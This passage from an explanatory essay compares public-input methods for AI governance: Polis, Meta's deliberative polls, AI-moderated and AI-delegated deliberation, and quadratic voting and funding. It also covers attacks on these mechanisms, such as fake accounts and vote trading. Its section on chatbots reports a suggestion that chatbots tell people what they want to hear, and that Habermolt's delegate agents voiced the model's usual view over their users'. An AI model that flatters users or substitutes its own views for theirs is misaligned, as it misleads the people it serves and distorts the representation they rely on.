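The other factors can quickly outweigh this help. Suppose the first five people to see a hospital technician's warning about a rare software fault all pass because they know nothing about hospital software. The pass rate is (1 + 5)/(2 + 5), or 6/7, and the agreement rate is 1/7. If all five had agreed instead, the rates would be 1/7 and 6/7, and with equal extremity the warning's priority would be 36² = 1,296 times higher. If only one later participant could confirm the warning, that person will probably never see it.

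Polis also shows statements less often when people reject them. After ten votes, a statement everyone agrees with has 121 times the priority of an equally extreme one that everyone disagrees with. Gelauff found that 82 per cent of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. This may be partly because participants imitate the popular statements they see.

The consensus score also favours bland statements. In March 2026, 62 people voted on 20 statements about AI in care, government and daily life. *Polis Deliberation Mirror* ranks the statements by overall support and by support in the least favourable group. Near the top were statements that people should know when AI helps decide their benefits, housing or health, and that schools should teach children to question AI. A proposal for a British regulator with power to shut down harmful systems came 14th, and a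 call to slow down AI until people better understand its effects came 16th, with 62 per cent support. A government probably needs advice on those two proposals more than on whether schools should teach children to question AI.

The exact order means little with so few people. Small and colleagues say the method needs at least dozens of participants, and one of the three groups here had about seven members.

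Organisers can learn more from Polis by looking beyond the statements with the most agreement. In December 2024, vTaiwan ran a Polis on regulating AI in which 104 people voted and the software found five groups. According to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), the organisers took the divisive statements into a workshop of 44 people, where moderators asked members of different groups to explain their views. Statements that many voters passed on are also worth reviewing, since they may contain knowledge that few people have. Huang and colleagues did not analyse the passes in their experiment, but they published the data so that others could.

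### How stable are the groups?

The consensus score depends on the groups, so an error in forming them can change the ranking. Grossi (2026) notes in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that principal component analysis was not designed for agree-or-disagree votes. The clustering may also place some people in a group whose centre is far from their own views.

The order in which votes arrive also affects the groups Polis finds, because it updates its map while people vote and starts each calculation from the previous one. Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone and got a different number of groups in 42 of 112 conversations, usually a larger one. Neither result is necessarily right. But if an organiser reports that the public split into two camps, that number may depend on when the votes arrived, and a statement that both camps liked might have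 been unpopular in a third.

Gelauff also cites a 2024 randomised trial in which a nationally representative sample saw several summaries of the same discussion. Participants felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, than by the one from Polis.

### Attacks and defences

Neither Small and colleagues nor Gelauff simulated a deliberate attack like those researchers have run on Chatbot Arena and Community Notes, though Gelauff excluded two conversations because of doubts about whether the votes were genuine.

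Polis is easy to join, but this also makes cheating easy. In its basic form, it identifies people by a browser cookie, so someone who clears the cookie can vote again as a new person. To make this harder, organisers can require a social media login or link Polis to their own accounts.

Fake accounts could do the most damage if the software treated them as a separate opinion group. Suppose a statement has 80 per cent support in each of two real groups, and so scores 0.64. Thirty fake accounts then join, reject this statement and others like it, and support the rest. If they form a third group, its agreement rate is 1/32, and the statement's score falls to 0.02. A statement with the same real support that the fake accounts also support would still score 0.62. But the attacker can't be sure of getting a separate group. Polis reported only two groups in three-quarters of the conversations Gelauff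 studied, and fake accounts absorbed into a larger group would do much less harm.

An easier way to attack a single statement is to pass on it early. Polis shows new statements quickly because it gives them high priority, so a few fake accounts that pass on one could make it almost disappear before many real people see it.

Random routing gives some protection because participants can't choose what to vote on next, so an attacker who wants to bury one statement may have to click through many others first. X's check on solicited ratings in Community Notes relies on the same principle. From March 2025 until July 2026, a bug made Polis choose statements with equal probability. New statements lost their extra chance of being seen, but early passes also no longer made them less likely to appear.

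Anthropic avoided most of these problems by recruiting participants through a survey company instead of publishing an open link. The same approach would now require the company to keep out AI agents.

Gelauff recommends that organisers clean the data and run their own analysis once voting ends, so they can remove suspicious votes and look at all the statements together. Running their own analysis also lets organisers try several groupings and publish the most convenient one. Announcing the method before voting starts would reduce the temptation to do this, and publishing the votes would let losing participants check the result.

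## Deliberative polls on chatbots, AI agents and AI law

For its Polis experiment, Anthropic recruited people who roughly matched the American population, but they voted alone on short statements, without debate. A deliberative poll starts from a similar sample and gives participants information and time to debate it with one another. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. His Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University has since run more than 150 of these polls (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, *DeliberationBench*, 2026).

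Most people have little reason to study a policy question, because one person's opinion almost never changes what a government or company does. Ordinary polls therefore collect many answers that people have barely thought about. Fishkin's method is meant to show what the public would think if it had studied the question.

### From the first survey to the second

The organisers draw a random sample of the population and ask its members to rate a list of proposals, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The participants then receive a briefing that explains the subject and gives arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee of outside experts checks the briefing for balance.

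Next, the participants meet in moderated groups of about ten. Each group discusses the proposals and agrees on questions for a panel of experts who hold competing views. Group discussions and panel sessions alternate for a day or a weekend. At the end, everyone answers the first survey again. The groups don't have to reach a consensus, so participants who still disagree with the rest of their group record that in the survey.

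A control group takes both surveys but sees no briefing and joins no discussion. Suppose support for a proposal rises from 40 to 55 per cent among the participants and from 40 to 45 per cent among the controls. Something outside the event, such as a news story, probably caused five points of the participants' rise, and the event caused the other ten.

### Why brigades and fake accounts stay out

Only people the organisers invite can join a deliberative poll, whereas anyone can answer a government consultation. A campaign group therefore can't send its members, and creating more accounts doesn't help an attacker unless they happen to be sampled. If someone planted 1,000 fake members in a survey company's panel of a million, a random sample of 4,000 would include about four of them.

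The American part of Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots began with about 4,000 interviews and ended with 393 participants, so four fake participants who all got through would have made up 1 per cent of the group. They would also have had to talk on video for a weekend, which is harder to automate than a questionnaire. AI agents could more easily get into a control group, since its members only fill in surveys.

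People can still refuse an invitation, so some self-selection remains. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how the polling firm YouGov recruited for that forum in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. YouGov interviewed about 16,300 members of its opt-in panels. A third were interested in taking part, and 1,545 (about 9 per cent of those interviewed) eventually did. The control group came from the same interested third, which makes the comparison fairer. But 74 per cent of the controls finished the study, against 39 per cent of the people invited to the event, so the participants were probably keener than the controls.

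YouGov weighted the answers to match each country's population by age, gender and education, and Chang and colleagues conclude that the results apply to the whole population. But this weighting can't correct for an interest in technology. Before the event, 59.5 per cent of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Anthropic's Polis researchers cited a finding that only 58 per cent of Americans had even heard of ChatGPT in 2023. More people had probably heard of it by October, when the forum met, but the sample must still have had a far higher share of chatbot users than the public.

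### Where a sponsor can have influence

Anyone who wants to influence a deliberative poll has to do so through the people who run it. Meta chose the subject and the four countries, all of which have many Meta users. The 38 proposals covered 12 questions about how chatbots should behave, such as how human they should seem and whether they should remember past conversations. None of the 12 was about whether companies should release such chatbots at all, or who should pay if one harms somebody.

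The wording of proposals also matters. One proposal would have let chatbots use "conversational tactics" to get users to express their deepest thoughts and feelings, "to offer the greatest potential support", as long as users knew about it. After deliberating, majorities in all four countries supported this. The proposal included a benefit to the user but not the company's interest in longer conversations, and a version that included both might have won less support.

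The briefing and the experts determine which facts and arguments every group hears. Meta develops the materials for its forums with Stanford and outside experts. In 2023 the advisory committee that checked the briefing also supplied many of the experts, so if its members had overlooked an argument, the experts might not have raised it either. Every group starts from the same briefing, so a mistake in it would bias them all in the same way.

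The control group shows whether the event changed people's minds, but not whether the briefing was slanted, because a fair briefing would change minds too. Organisers could check for slant by giving half the groups a briefing written by the sponsor's critics and comparing the results.

### Meta's forums of 2023 and 2024

Meta held its first forum on generative AI over a weekend in October 2023. The table, based on figures from Chang and colleagues, shows the percentage of participants who supported each of four of the forum's proposals before and after deliberating.

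| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| They should use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| They should be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
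| They should offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |

Participants mostly accepted features they could see and control, but they did not always move towards the strictest rule. Before the discussions, 34 per cent of the Americans wanted chatbots to disclose in every reply that they were AI, which was the most popular option. Afterwards 19 per cent did, and most preferred occasional reminders or a notice at sign-up.

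Some disagreements remained after the event. American men were still about 20 points more favourable than women to letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots. Before the event, Americans under 45 were 20 to 40 points more favourable than older Americans to several proposals on relationships, and these gaps narrowed only slightly.

Small changes in these tables should be treated with caution. Testing 38 proposals in four countries produced 152 comparisons, and about eight would pass the usual 5 per cent significance test by chance even if deliberation had no effect. The tests also treat participants as independent, although people who spent a weekend in the same group influenced one another. The falls in support for using conversations without telling the user are more reliable because they were large and appeared in all four countries.

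In October 2024, Meta put questions about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Another 1,033 people served as controls, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). Participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, if users know about it and can control it, and they preferred agents adapted to their culture over standard ones. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks without making clear what the agents were doing.

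Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes the result as broad support for "a vision for personalized AI". It mentions the conditions on that support, but a critic could just as fairly describe the same answers as a demand for limits on personalisation.

### Glasses, agents and Colorado's AI law

In November 2025, 319 Americans deliberated for Meta about AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports the results in enough detail to show how easy it is to misread a rise in support. The first three columns of figures are percentages.

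| Proposal | Support | Oppose | Don't know | Average score (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses should always process the surroundings and decide for themselves when to record | 18 → 16 | 55 → 73 | 13 → 4 | 3.1 → 2.4 |
| Governments should decide how people use the glasses in public | 32 → 39 | 49 → 46 | 11 → 3 | 4.1 → 4.3 |
| There should be no rules on using them in public | 36 → 24 | 48 → 65 | 8 → 0 | 4.2 → 3.2 |

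Support for government rules rose by seven points, but the share of people without an opinion fell by about as much, and the average score barely moved. Undecided people probably took sides while few others changed their minds. The average scores for recording and for having no rules clearly fell, so deliberation seems to have changed people's minds on those two questions.

Meta also joined Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft in an Industry-Wide Forum that month. Stanford brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents. Academics and non-profit organisations, including the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefing, according to *People Shaping AI* from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. Participants favoured agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones, but became more open to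 this if an agent had to get the user's approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* notes that they also wanted agents to ask about cultural preferences instead of guessing them from location or language. The published summaries give no before-and-after percentages.

On asking permission, the Collective Intelligence Project's international survey had given much the same answer more cheaply, without any deliberation.

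A month earlier, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had held a poll on Colorado's AI Act, described in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The Act, passed in 2024, required companies that use AI for important decisions about people to assess the risks, guard against discrimination and notify the people affected. The poll covered the Act's proposals for work, healthcare, housing, consumer rights and legal responsibility. It involved 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The summary doesn't report how participants' opinions changed.

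The Colorado group was too small to measure state opinion precisely. In a group of 52, a result near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the poll could not distinguish a clear majority from an even split. The national group's margin was about seven points.

Colorado then narrowed the law, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). A bill to scale it back had passed both chambers by May 2026, after two years of task forces, failed deals and a lawsuit by Elon Musk, according to Rutgers' Bloustein School's *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026). The legislature had no obligation to consider the 254 deliberators' conclusions.

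### What the sponsors changed

Meta says its teams use the results in product and policy decisions, and it promises to publish updates on what it has done. Its main page about the forums names one concrete change, "mute assist", an automatic speech-detection tool for creators of virtual worlds. The tool came from an earlier forum on bullying in the metaverse. Meta's pages on the 2024 and 2025 AI forums, updated in March 2026, list findings but no product changes.

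Meta (2024) said that the first AI forum had been important in shaping its AI products, but gave no example. Even a product change that matched the forum's results would be weak evidence of the forum's influence, because a company may add a button for deleting chat history for many reasons. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said that the industry-wide results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which suggests that Cohere heard support for what it was already doing.

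Meta could report what it did with each proposal, as OpenAI did in broader terms after its 2025 consultation. Participants would then know whether the company acted on their answers, and outsiders could see whether it ignored the ones it disliked.

### What participants learned

Deliberation taught people a modest amount about chatbots. In 2023 participants answered five factual questions before and after the event, and the briefing contained all the answers. The average share of correct answers rose from 41 to 50 per cent among Americans, from 36 to 48 among Germans, from 35 to 45 among Spaniards and from 30 to 34 among Brazilians.

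In every country, participants improved most on what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or present false information as fact. Half of the Americans still got this wrong afterwards, and three-quarters could not say what kind of data language models learn from. Chang and colleagues found that on questions with a single right answer, gains came with fewer "don't know" responses. They conclude that participants mostly filled gaps in their knowledge instead of correcting false beliefs.

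Most of the proposals concerned values, such as how much privacy to give up for convenience, but some opinions depended on facts. The share of Brazilians who agreed that chatbots increase the spread of fake news fell from 41 to 32 per cent, while Germans and Americans hardly changed their views. Nobody has shown whether the Brazilians' views became more or less accurate.

The same difficulty affects opinions about AI in general. In all ten national samples from 2023 to 2025, more people thought AI had a positive effect on their lives after deliberating than before. The increase ranged from one percentage point in South Africa to 12 in Turkey. In the American samples, the share before deliberation fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 38 per cent in 2025, but it rose during both events.

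This pattern could reflect slanted briefings, since Meta sells AI products and took part in all the forums. It could also arise because people fear unfamiliar technology less once they understand it. Both explanations may be partly right. Participants also turned against things that might have suited Meta, such as glasses that record without asking, which slanted briefings would not easily explain. Better understanding may not be the whole explanation either, because participants gained only modest knowledge and some tried a chatbot for the first time around the event. In the United States, the share who had used one rose from 60 to 71 per cent, so the change may owe as much to a first pleasant experience as to the arguments.

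These polls provide little information about the most serious AI risks because their questions were about products. None of the questions described above asked participants to estimate the chance of a disaster. A group with an hour's briefing could still judge how much risk is acceptable if specialists first gave them estimates of that chance.

### The legitimacy of deliberation that companies pay for

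Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy. In *Big Tech-Driven Deliberative Projects*, Malkin and Alnemr compare why each company commissioned its project, what participants were asked to decide and what resulted, then assess the projects against the broader hopes of deliberative democracy. Meta's forums do poorly on results because the company set the agenda and was free to ignore the answers, and citizens who dislike the outcome can't vote the company out.

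Participants in all four countries rated the small-group discussions above 8 out of 10 in 2023. This shows that they felt well treated, which is only part of legitimacy. The people affected include everyone who uses the chatbots, almost none of whom have heard of the forum.

The organisers reply that the realistic alternative is worse. Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford lab, warns in *Let the Public Govern AI* that without public input, teams under pressure to move fast will keep making these decisions in private, and the public will learn the consequences only from investigative journalists. Broxmeyer (2024), writing for Meta in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, says the company published the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them. Publication also lets critics compare Meta's products with what the participants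 asked for. The industry-wide format makes it harder for one company to shape the agenda alone, though all six sponsors sell or use AI and may share an interest in avoiding some questions.

Some critics object to the method regardless of who funds it. If 400 people change their minds over a weekend, their new opinions may no longer match those of the public they represent. People who did not take part can reasonably ask why a stranger's change of mind should count as theirs. Defenders answer that the result shows what people like them would think after the same preparation. That is a reason to consider the result, but it is a weaker basis for speaking for people than having asked them.

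Public authorities can ignore these results too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that deliberation among randomly chosen citizens is only one part of a healthy democracy. Its main example is President Macron's citizens' assemblies in France, which it says failed to remedy discontent.

### AI as moderator

Deliberative polls are expensive because they need moderators for many small groups. Stanford now uses a video platform that moderates them automatically. It keeps a queue of speakers, limits each turn to about 45 seconds, prompts people who have not spoken and intervenes when someone is uncivil. It also prompts the group to check whether they have covered the arguments before moving on. The queue limits one kind of confident noise by preventing the most talkative person in a group from taking all the time.

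AI could make such discussions possible among tens of thousands of people instead of dozens, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). But in a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, those told that AI would run parts of a deliberation were less willing to join and expected a worse discussion than those told that humans would run them. If people who distrust AI also turn down real invitations, an AI-moderated poll about AI will lose many of the people whose worries it should record.

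Before the 2025 forum on glasses, participants could also question a chatbot that answered only from the briefing materials, and 56.5 per cent did. This helps people who find a long document hard to read. It also gives the sponsor or organiser another way to influence opinion, because a chatbot that explains one side's arguments more vividly could sway participants even if the briefing is balanced.

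### AI as mediator and delegate

The Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, does more to help a group reach agreement. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024. Each participant writes an opinion, and a language model drafts a statement that the whole group might accept. The participants criticise the draft, and the model revises it. In a large British study, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, according to *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026). A statement that everyone can accept may still avoid the hardest issue, as the most popular statements on Polis often did. Participants also have to read and write, which limits how many people will take part.

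Low and colleagues tried to remove that limit with Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate for absent users. An agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a written memory. At regular intervals it looks for new discussions, joins those where it seems to know enough about the user's views, and writes an opinion. It also ranks possible group statements and may propose one of its own.

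The site picks the winner with the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. A statement wins outright if it beats every other statement, meaning that more agents prefer it in each pairing. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method chooses by comparing the strongest chains of victories linking each pair. Users can correct their agents at any time, and the site then recalculates the result.

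The agents sounded too much alike. The researchers scored the similarity of the opinions within each discussion. Opinions that agents wrote unaided scored 0.745, against 0.649 for those based on a fresh interview about the topic (though there were only 33 of these). In one discussion, 36 of 54 unaided opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. The agents seem to have expressed the language model's usual view of the subject more than their users' views.

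This resembles a fake-account attack, though no one is attacking. The 54 agents appear to represent 54 people, but much of what they submit may come from a single source, so a vote among them could count the same opinion many times. Users rarely caught the problem. Of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only eight revised one, although the site emailed them each week about something their agent had done.

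The winning statements also tended to be vague. Two AI judges rated how easily a policymaker could act on them, giving averages of 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5. Statements from a single language model that read all the opinions and was told to be specific averaged 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed about whether this model's statements represented the agents' views well. Both judges worked from the stored profiles and opinions, so their ratings don't measure whether the human users would have agreed with any of the statements.

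### Do chatbots change minds in the same way?

If a short conversation with a chatbot had the same effect as a weekend of deliberation, far more people could benefit. Hewitt and colleagues tested part of this idea with 4,088 Americans, using 65 proposals from four earlier Stanford polls, including Meta's 2023 forum. They randomly assigned each person one topic and one of six language models from 2025. Three-quarters discussed the topic with the model. The rest chatted with it about travel, to show whether merely using a chatbot would change their views.

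The conversations on the topic lasted ten minutes on average. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion with the change in the original poll. The two changes were positively related for both the American political questions and Meta's questions about chatbots, but not for the travel conversations. The six models had similar effects, although participants rated some as much more accurate or enjoyable than others.

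In the original polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on the 0–10 scale, but it did not shrink after the chatbot conversations. Opinions became slightly more spread out after those conversations, though the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear, whereas a person from the other party is more likely to object. If so, talking with opponents in a deliberative group affects disagreement in a way that good information alone doesn't.

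Chatbots and deliberative polls may move opinion in the same direction without either leading people to the truth. The experts in a deliberative poll and the text that trains language models may draw on the same mainstream sources, so both could pass on the same error. The polls date from 2019 to 2023, and opinions or facts about AI may have changed since. A company could also instruct its chatbot to persuade, and earlier experiments found that models instructed this way change opinions more than the chatbots in this comparison did. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend investigating cases where a chatbot and deliberation move people in opposite directions, especially if the chatbot's effect would benefit its maker.

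## Quadratic voting: Colorado, Gitcoin and the LessWrong Review

In a deliberative poll, participants rate each proposal separately, so someone who likes everything can give every proposal a 10. Quadratic voting makes voters prioritize by giving each of them a budget of credits to spend on a list of issues. Casting n votes for or against one issue costs n² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. A voter with 100 credits can buy 10 votes on a single issue or 5 on each of four.

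A voter who spends everything on one cause casts 10 votes, while someone who buys a single vote on each of 100 issues casts 100. Matt Prewitt, president of the RadicalxChange foundation, which promotes the method, told The Colorado Sun that this "imposes a cost on fanaticism".

### Why the price is a square

The first vote on an issue costs 1 credit, the second costs 3, the third costs 5, and so on. A sensible voter keeps buying until the next vote would cost more than it is worth to them. Someone who values each vote at 10 credits buys five, because the fifth costs 9 and the sixth would cost 11. Someone who cares twice as much, and values each vote at 20 credits, buys ten.

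Under other pricing rules, the votes people buy would not be proportional to how much they care. If every vote cost the same, people would put their whole budget on their favourite issue. If n votes cost n³ credits, someone who cared four times as much as a neighbour would buy only about twice as many votes. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014), by the statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl, analyses a version in which people pay real money. As the number of voters grows, the outcome approaches the one with the greatest total benefit, and Lalley and Weyl find that only squared prices have this property.

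Weyl and the law professor Eric Posner made the political case for quadratic voting in *Voting Squared* (2015). When everyone has one vote, a majority that barely cares can override a minority that cares a great deal. If 60 people mildly favour a new data centre and buy one vote each, while 40 people who live beside it buy three each, the neighbours win by 120 votes to 60. Posner adds that without quadratic voting, minorities who can't win an ordinary vote have to rely on protests, strikes and boycotts.

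Selling votes for money would favour the rich, so most organisers give everyone the same number of free credits. Votes then show only how much people care about an issue compared with the rest of the ballot. A voter with 100 credits who cares a third more about issue A than issue B spends them all on 8 votes for A and 6 for B, and so does someone who feels ten times as strongly about both. If the ballot has only one issue, everyone spends all their credits on it and the result is an ordinary vote. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) noted that theorists had not yet formalised this version, although it was the version organisers were most likely to use.

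### Comparisons with ordinary surveys and votes

*Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a budget changes how people answer surveys. About 3,200 registered American voters gave their opinions on ten policies, including abortion, the minimum wage and background checks for gun buyers. Some rated each policy on a seven-point scale, some had 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the policies, and some did both.

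People using credits thought harder about their answers. They revised their votes on about 35 per cent of the policies, against 8 per cent for those using the scale, and spent about 30 seconds longer. Among those who used both methods, 13.1 per cent took a strong position on at least eight of the ten policies with the scale, compared with 7.2 per cent with credits.

The researchers then asked which issues people wanted information about so that they could take action. On the scale, 42 per cent of the strongest supporters asked for it. Voting with credits showed further differences among strong supporters, as those who had bought four or more votes were more likely to ask than those who had bought three. This is some evidence that the number of votes measures how much people care, although asking only took ticking a box.

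Fewer people than expected cast zero votes on an issue, perhaps because they spent a few leftover credits on issues they had no view about. Respondents liked the credit survey slightly less (7.9 out of 10, against 8.5), and some complained that the budget kept them from saying how they really felt.

*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) reports that later experiments by Cheng and colleagues also found that quadratic surveys measured people's preferences more accurately. These experiments tested whether a survey records what people want, not whether their beliefs are true.

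Casella and Sanchez (2019), in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, compared quadratic voting with majority voting. They asked Californians about four ballot proposals and used the answers to simulate thousands of elections. Quadratic voting produced higher average benefits than majority voting. It also did better on average than a simpler system that gave each person one bonus vote to use on any proposal, but it more often let a minority win when the majority had more to lose in total.

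### Extra accounts and traded votes

Each additional vote on an issue takes more credits than the last, which gives people a reason to split their credits across accounts. One person who puts 100 credits on an issue gets 10 votes. If the same person can divide those credits equally among four accounts, each account gets 5 votes, for a total of 20. If each account has its own budget of 100 credits, the four together can get 40 votes.

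If every new account gets its own budget, quadratic voting is as vulnerable to fake accounts as an ordinary vote, where four accounts also have four times the influence. Unlike an ordinary vote, it also lets people gain influence by splitting one budget across several accounts. This matters most where people vote with money or tokens that they can move between accounts. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) estimated the effect for several cryptocurrency projects whose holders vote with their tokens. If Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, counted votes by square roots, an attacker with many accounts could match all the honest votes with about $75,000, compared with about $300 million if it counted tokens directly. The estimate uses past votes, so it leaves out any holders who would turn up to oppose an obvious attack.

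Two real people can gain by trading support. Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 credits each, and Ana cares only about issue A and Ben only about issue B. Each can buy 10 votes on their own issue. If they agree to put 50 credits on each issue instead, each buys √50, or about 7.1 votes, on both, so each issue gets about 14.1 votes instead of 10. With 25 people and 25 issues, each issue would get 50 votes. Trading is also a problem in an ordinary ballot, where Ana and Ben could raise support for each issue from one vote to two. But quadratic voting was supposed to make people use more credits to gain more influence, and trading gives them more influence for the same credits.

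Each trader also has to trust the other. If Ana keeps the bargain and Ben secretly spends all 100 credits on B, then B gets 17.1 votes and A gets 7.1. Secret ballots make this cheating easy, which discourages trades between strangers. Parties and campaign groups can trade more safely because their members trust each other or already want the same things.

Whoever writes the ballot also has influence. A group with enough credits to cast 10 votes against one harmful proposal can cast only 5 against each of four, so an opponent could add more such proposals to use up the group's credits.

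### Colorado's spending bills

In spring 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives had more than 100 bills that together would have cost over $120 million, but only $40 million was available. The year before, each member had picked 15 bills, which produced what Representative Chris Hansen called a "big blob" of bills with similar vote totals.

This time 41 lawmakers each received 100 credits to spend on 107 bills, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*. They voted anonymously, and nobody spent all their credits on one bill. A bill on equal pay for women won by a wide margin, and five of the top ten were health bills.

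Leaders treated the ranking as advice. The Colorado Sun reported that they funded some low-ranked bills they thought essential, such as an overhaul of the sales tax system. Two of the session's most important measures, on sports betting and tax refunds, also ranked low. Hansen thought members had saved their credits because they expected these measures to get money anyway. A low total can therefore mean either that voters don't care about a bill or that they expect it to be funded without their votes.

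Hansen said that the House would "undoubtedly" have funded many of the same bills under another system, but that the vote gave leaders a clearer signal. Senate Democrats ranked their favourite bills that year, and Senator Rachel Zenzinger, who ran their process, found ranking more straightforward. Members of the two chambers knew different bills well, so comparing their results can't show which method worked better.

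The method spread to the Senate in 2021 and to Senate Republicans in 2022, according to RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*. Some state agencies also used it, and members of their working groups argued for different priorities before they voted.

Hansen liked anonymous voting because it freed lawmakers from pressure by their colleagues, but its secrecy caused the trouble. The public could not see which lawmakers had supported which bills, and party leaders withheld even the totals until 2023. Former senator Kerry Donovan warned that lobbyists could manipulate the process, according to KUNC's *Transparency concerns linger after Colorado Democrats release secret survey results* (2023).

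In January 2024 a judge found that the anonymous votes broke the state's open meetings law. The Denver District Court's *Order re: Determination of Questions of Law* (2024) called quadratic voting a "useful tool" that lawmakers could use if they followed the transparency laws. The Colorado Sun reported that lawmakers could have kept it by publishing each member's votes, but by April House Democrats had replaced it with a new process.

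The ruling applies to elected representatives, whose voters need to know what they did. Members of the public could still vote secretly, which would make it harder for anyone who bought or traded for a vote to check that the voter had kept the bargain.

### Gitcoin's matching funds

Gitcoin is a crowdfunding platform, mostly for free software, that adds money from sponsors to people's donations. From 2018 it used quadratic funding, a relative of quadratic voting that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Weyl set out in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018). A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

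funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots of their gifts add up to 100, and the formula squares that sum to award $10,000. The donors gave $100, so the subsidy is $9,900. If one person gives $100, the formula awards $100 and there is no subsidy. Gitcoin's sponsors provide a fixed pool, usually $50,000 to $200,000 a round, so the platform scales the subsidies to fit it.

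This rewards fake wide support as much as real wide support. If the lone donor splits the $100 evenly across 100 accounts, that project also qualifies for $9,900. In a round with only these two projects and a $100,000 pool, each would receive $50,000. A donor who secretly owned the project would also get the $100 back.

Gitcoin had many such accounts. *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 11* (Bernardineli, 2021) estimated that 6.4 per cent of users in the eleventh round were fake, that the checks caught about 83 per cent of them, and that the fraud cost only 0.61 per cent of the funding. The platform flagged 27.9 per cent of users in the twelfth round (Bernardineli, 2021, *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12*). In the fourteenth, it flagged 16,073 of 44,886 contributors, or 36 per cent, and valued the fraud it had prevented at $879,000 (Gitcoin, *GR14 Governance Brief*).

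Many of these accounts probably belonged to people who expected a cryptocurrency project to give free tokens to active users, and who spread small donations across them to look active. Their donations still distorted the funding, even if they didn't care which projects won.

Gitcoin reviewed projects by hand, deactivated suspicious accounts and introduced an identity check called Gitcoin Passport. *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024) explains that users had to link one or more social media accounts and pay some tokens.

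Identity checks don't stop real people from trading donations. If two project owners each have $100 and donate it to their own projects, neither earns a subsidy. If each gives $50 to both projects, the formula awards each project (√50 + √50)² = $200, including a $100 subsidy. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) shows that an owner whose partner doesn't donate in return loses money. But projects can take part in every round, so a partner who cheats may lose later support.

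Donors can have the same effect without planning it. Miller, Weyl and Kanich interviewed eight volunteers who managed funding rounds, and six complained that the formula favoured the most popular projects. One said donors had no time to read all the descriptions, so they chose projects whose names they remembered. Another said projects with many friends in the cryptocurrency world could "slightly farm the mechanism".

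The researchers also proved that the formula gives too much to a project when its donors care about one another as well as about the project. In their example, two people benefit from one project and only one person benefits from another, but that person has many loyal friends who donate. As the number of friends grows, the second project takes the whole pool. A project backed by a well-connected group can therefore get more money than a better project, without any fake accounts or lies.

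One remedy is connection-oriented quadratic funding, which applies the principle of bridging to donations by reducing the subsidy that closely connected donors can generate together. Within about 18 months, organisers had used it in 89 per cent of Gitcoin's rounds and distributed just over $4 million. Round managers preferred it and thought it fairer, and it did better in simulations, but its designers ran both evaluations. A group that learned how the platform measured connections could also try to hide its own.

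### When the strongest feelings are mistaken

Strong feelings are often a reason to give someone more weight on questions about values. For example, a patient who depends on a diagnostic AI system has more at stake than someone who will never use it. On questions of fact, giving more weight to strong feelings helps only if the people who feel most strongly also know most.

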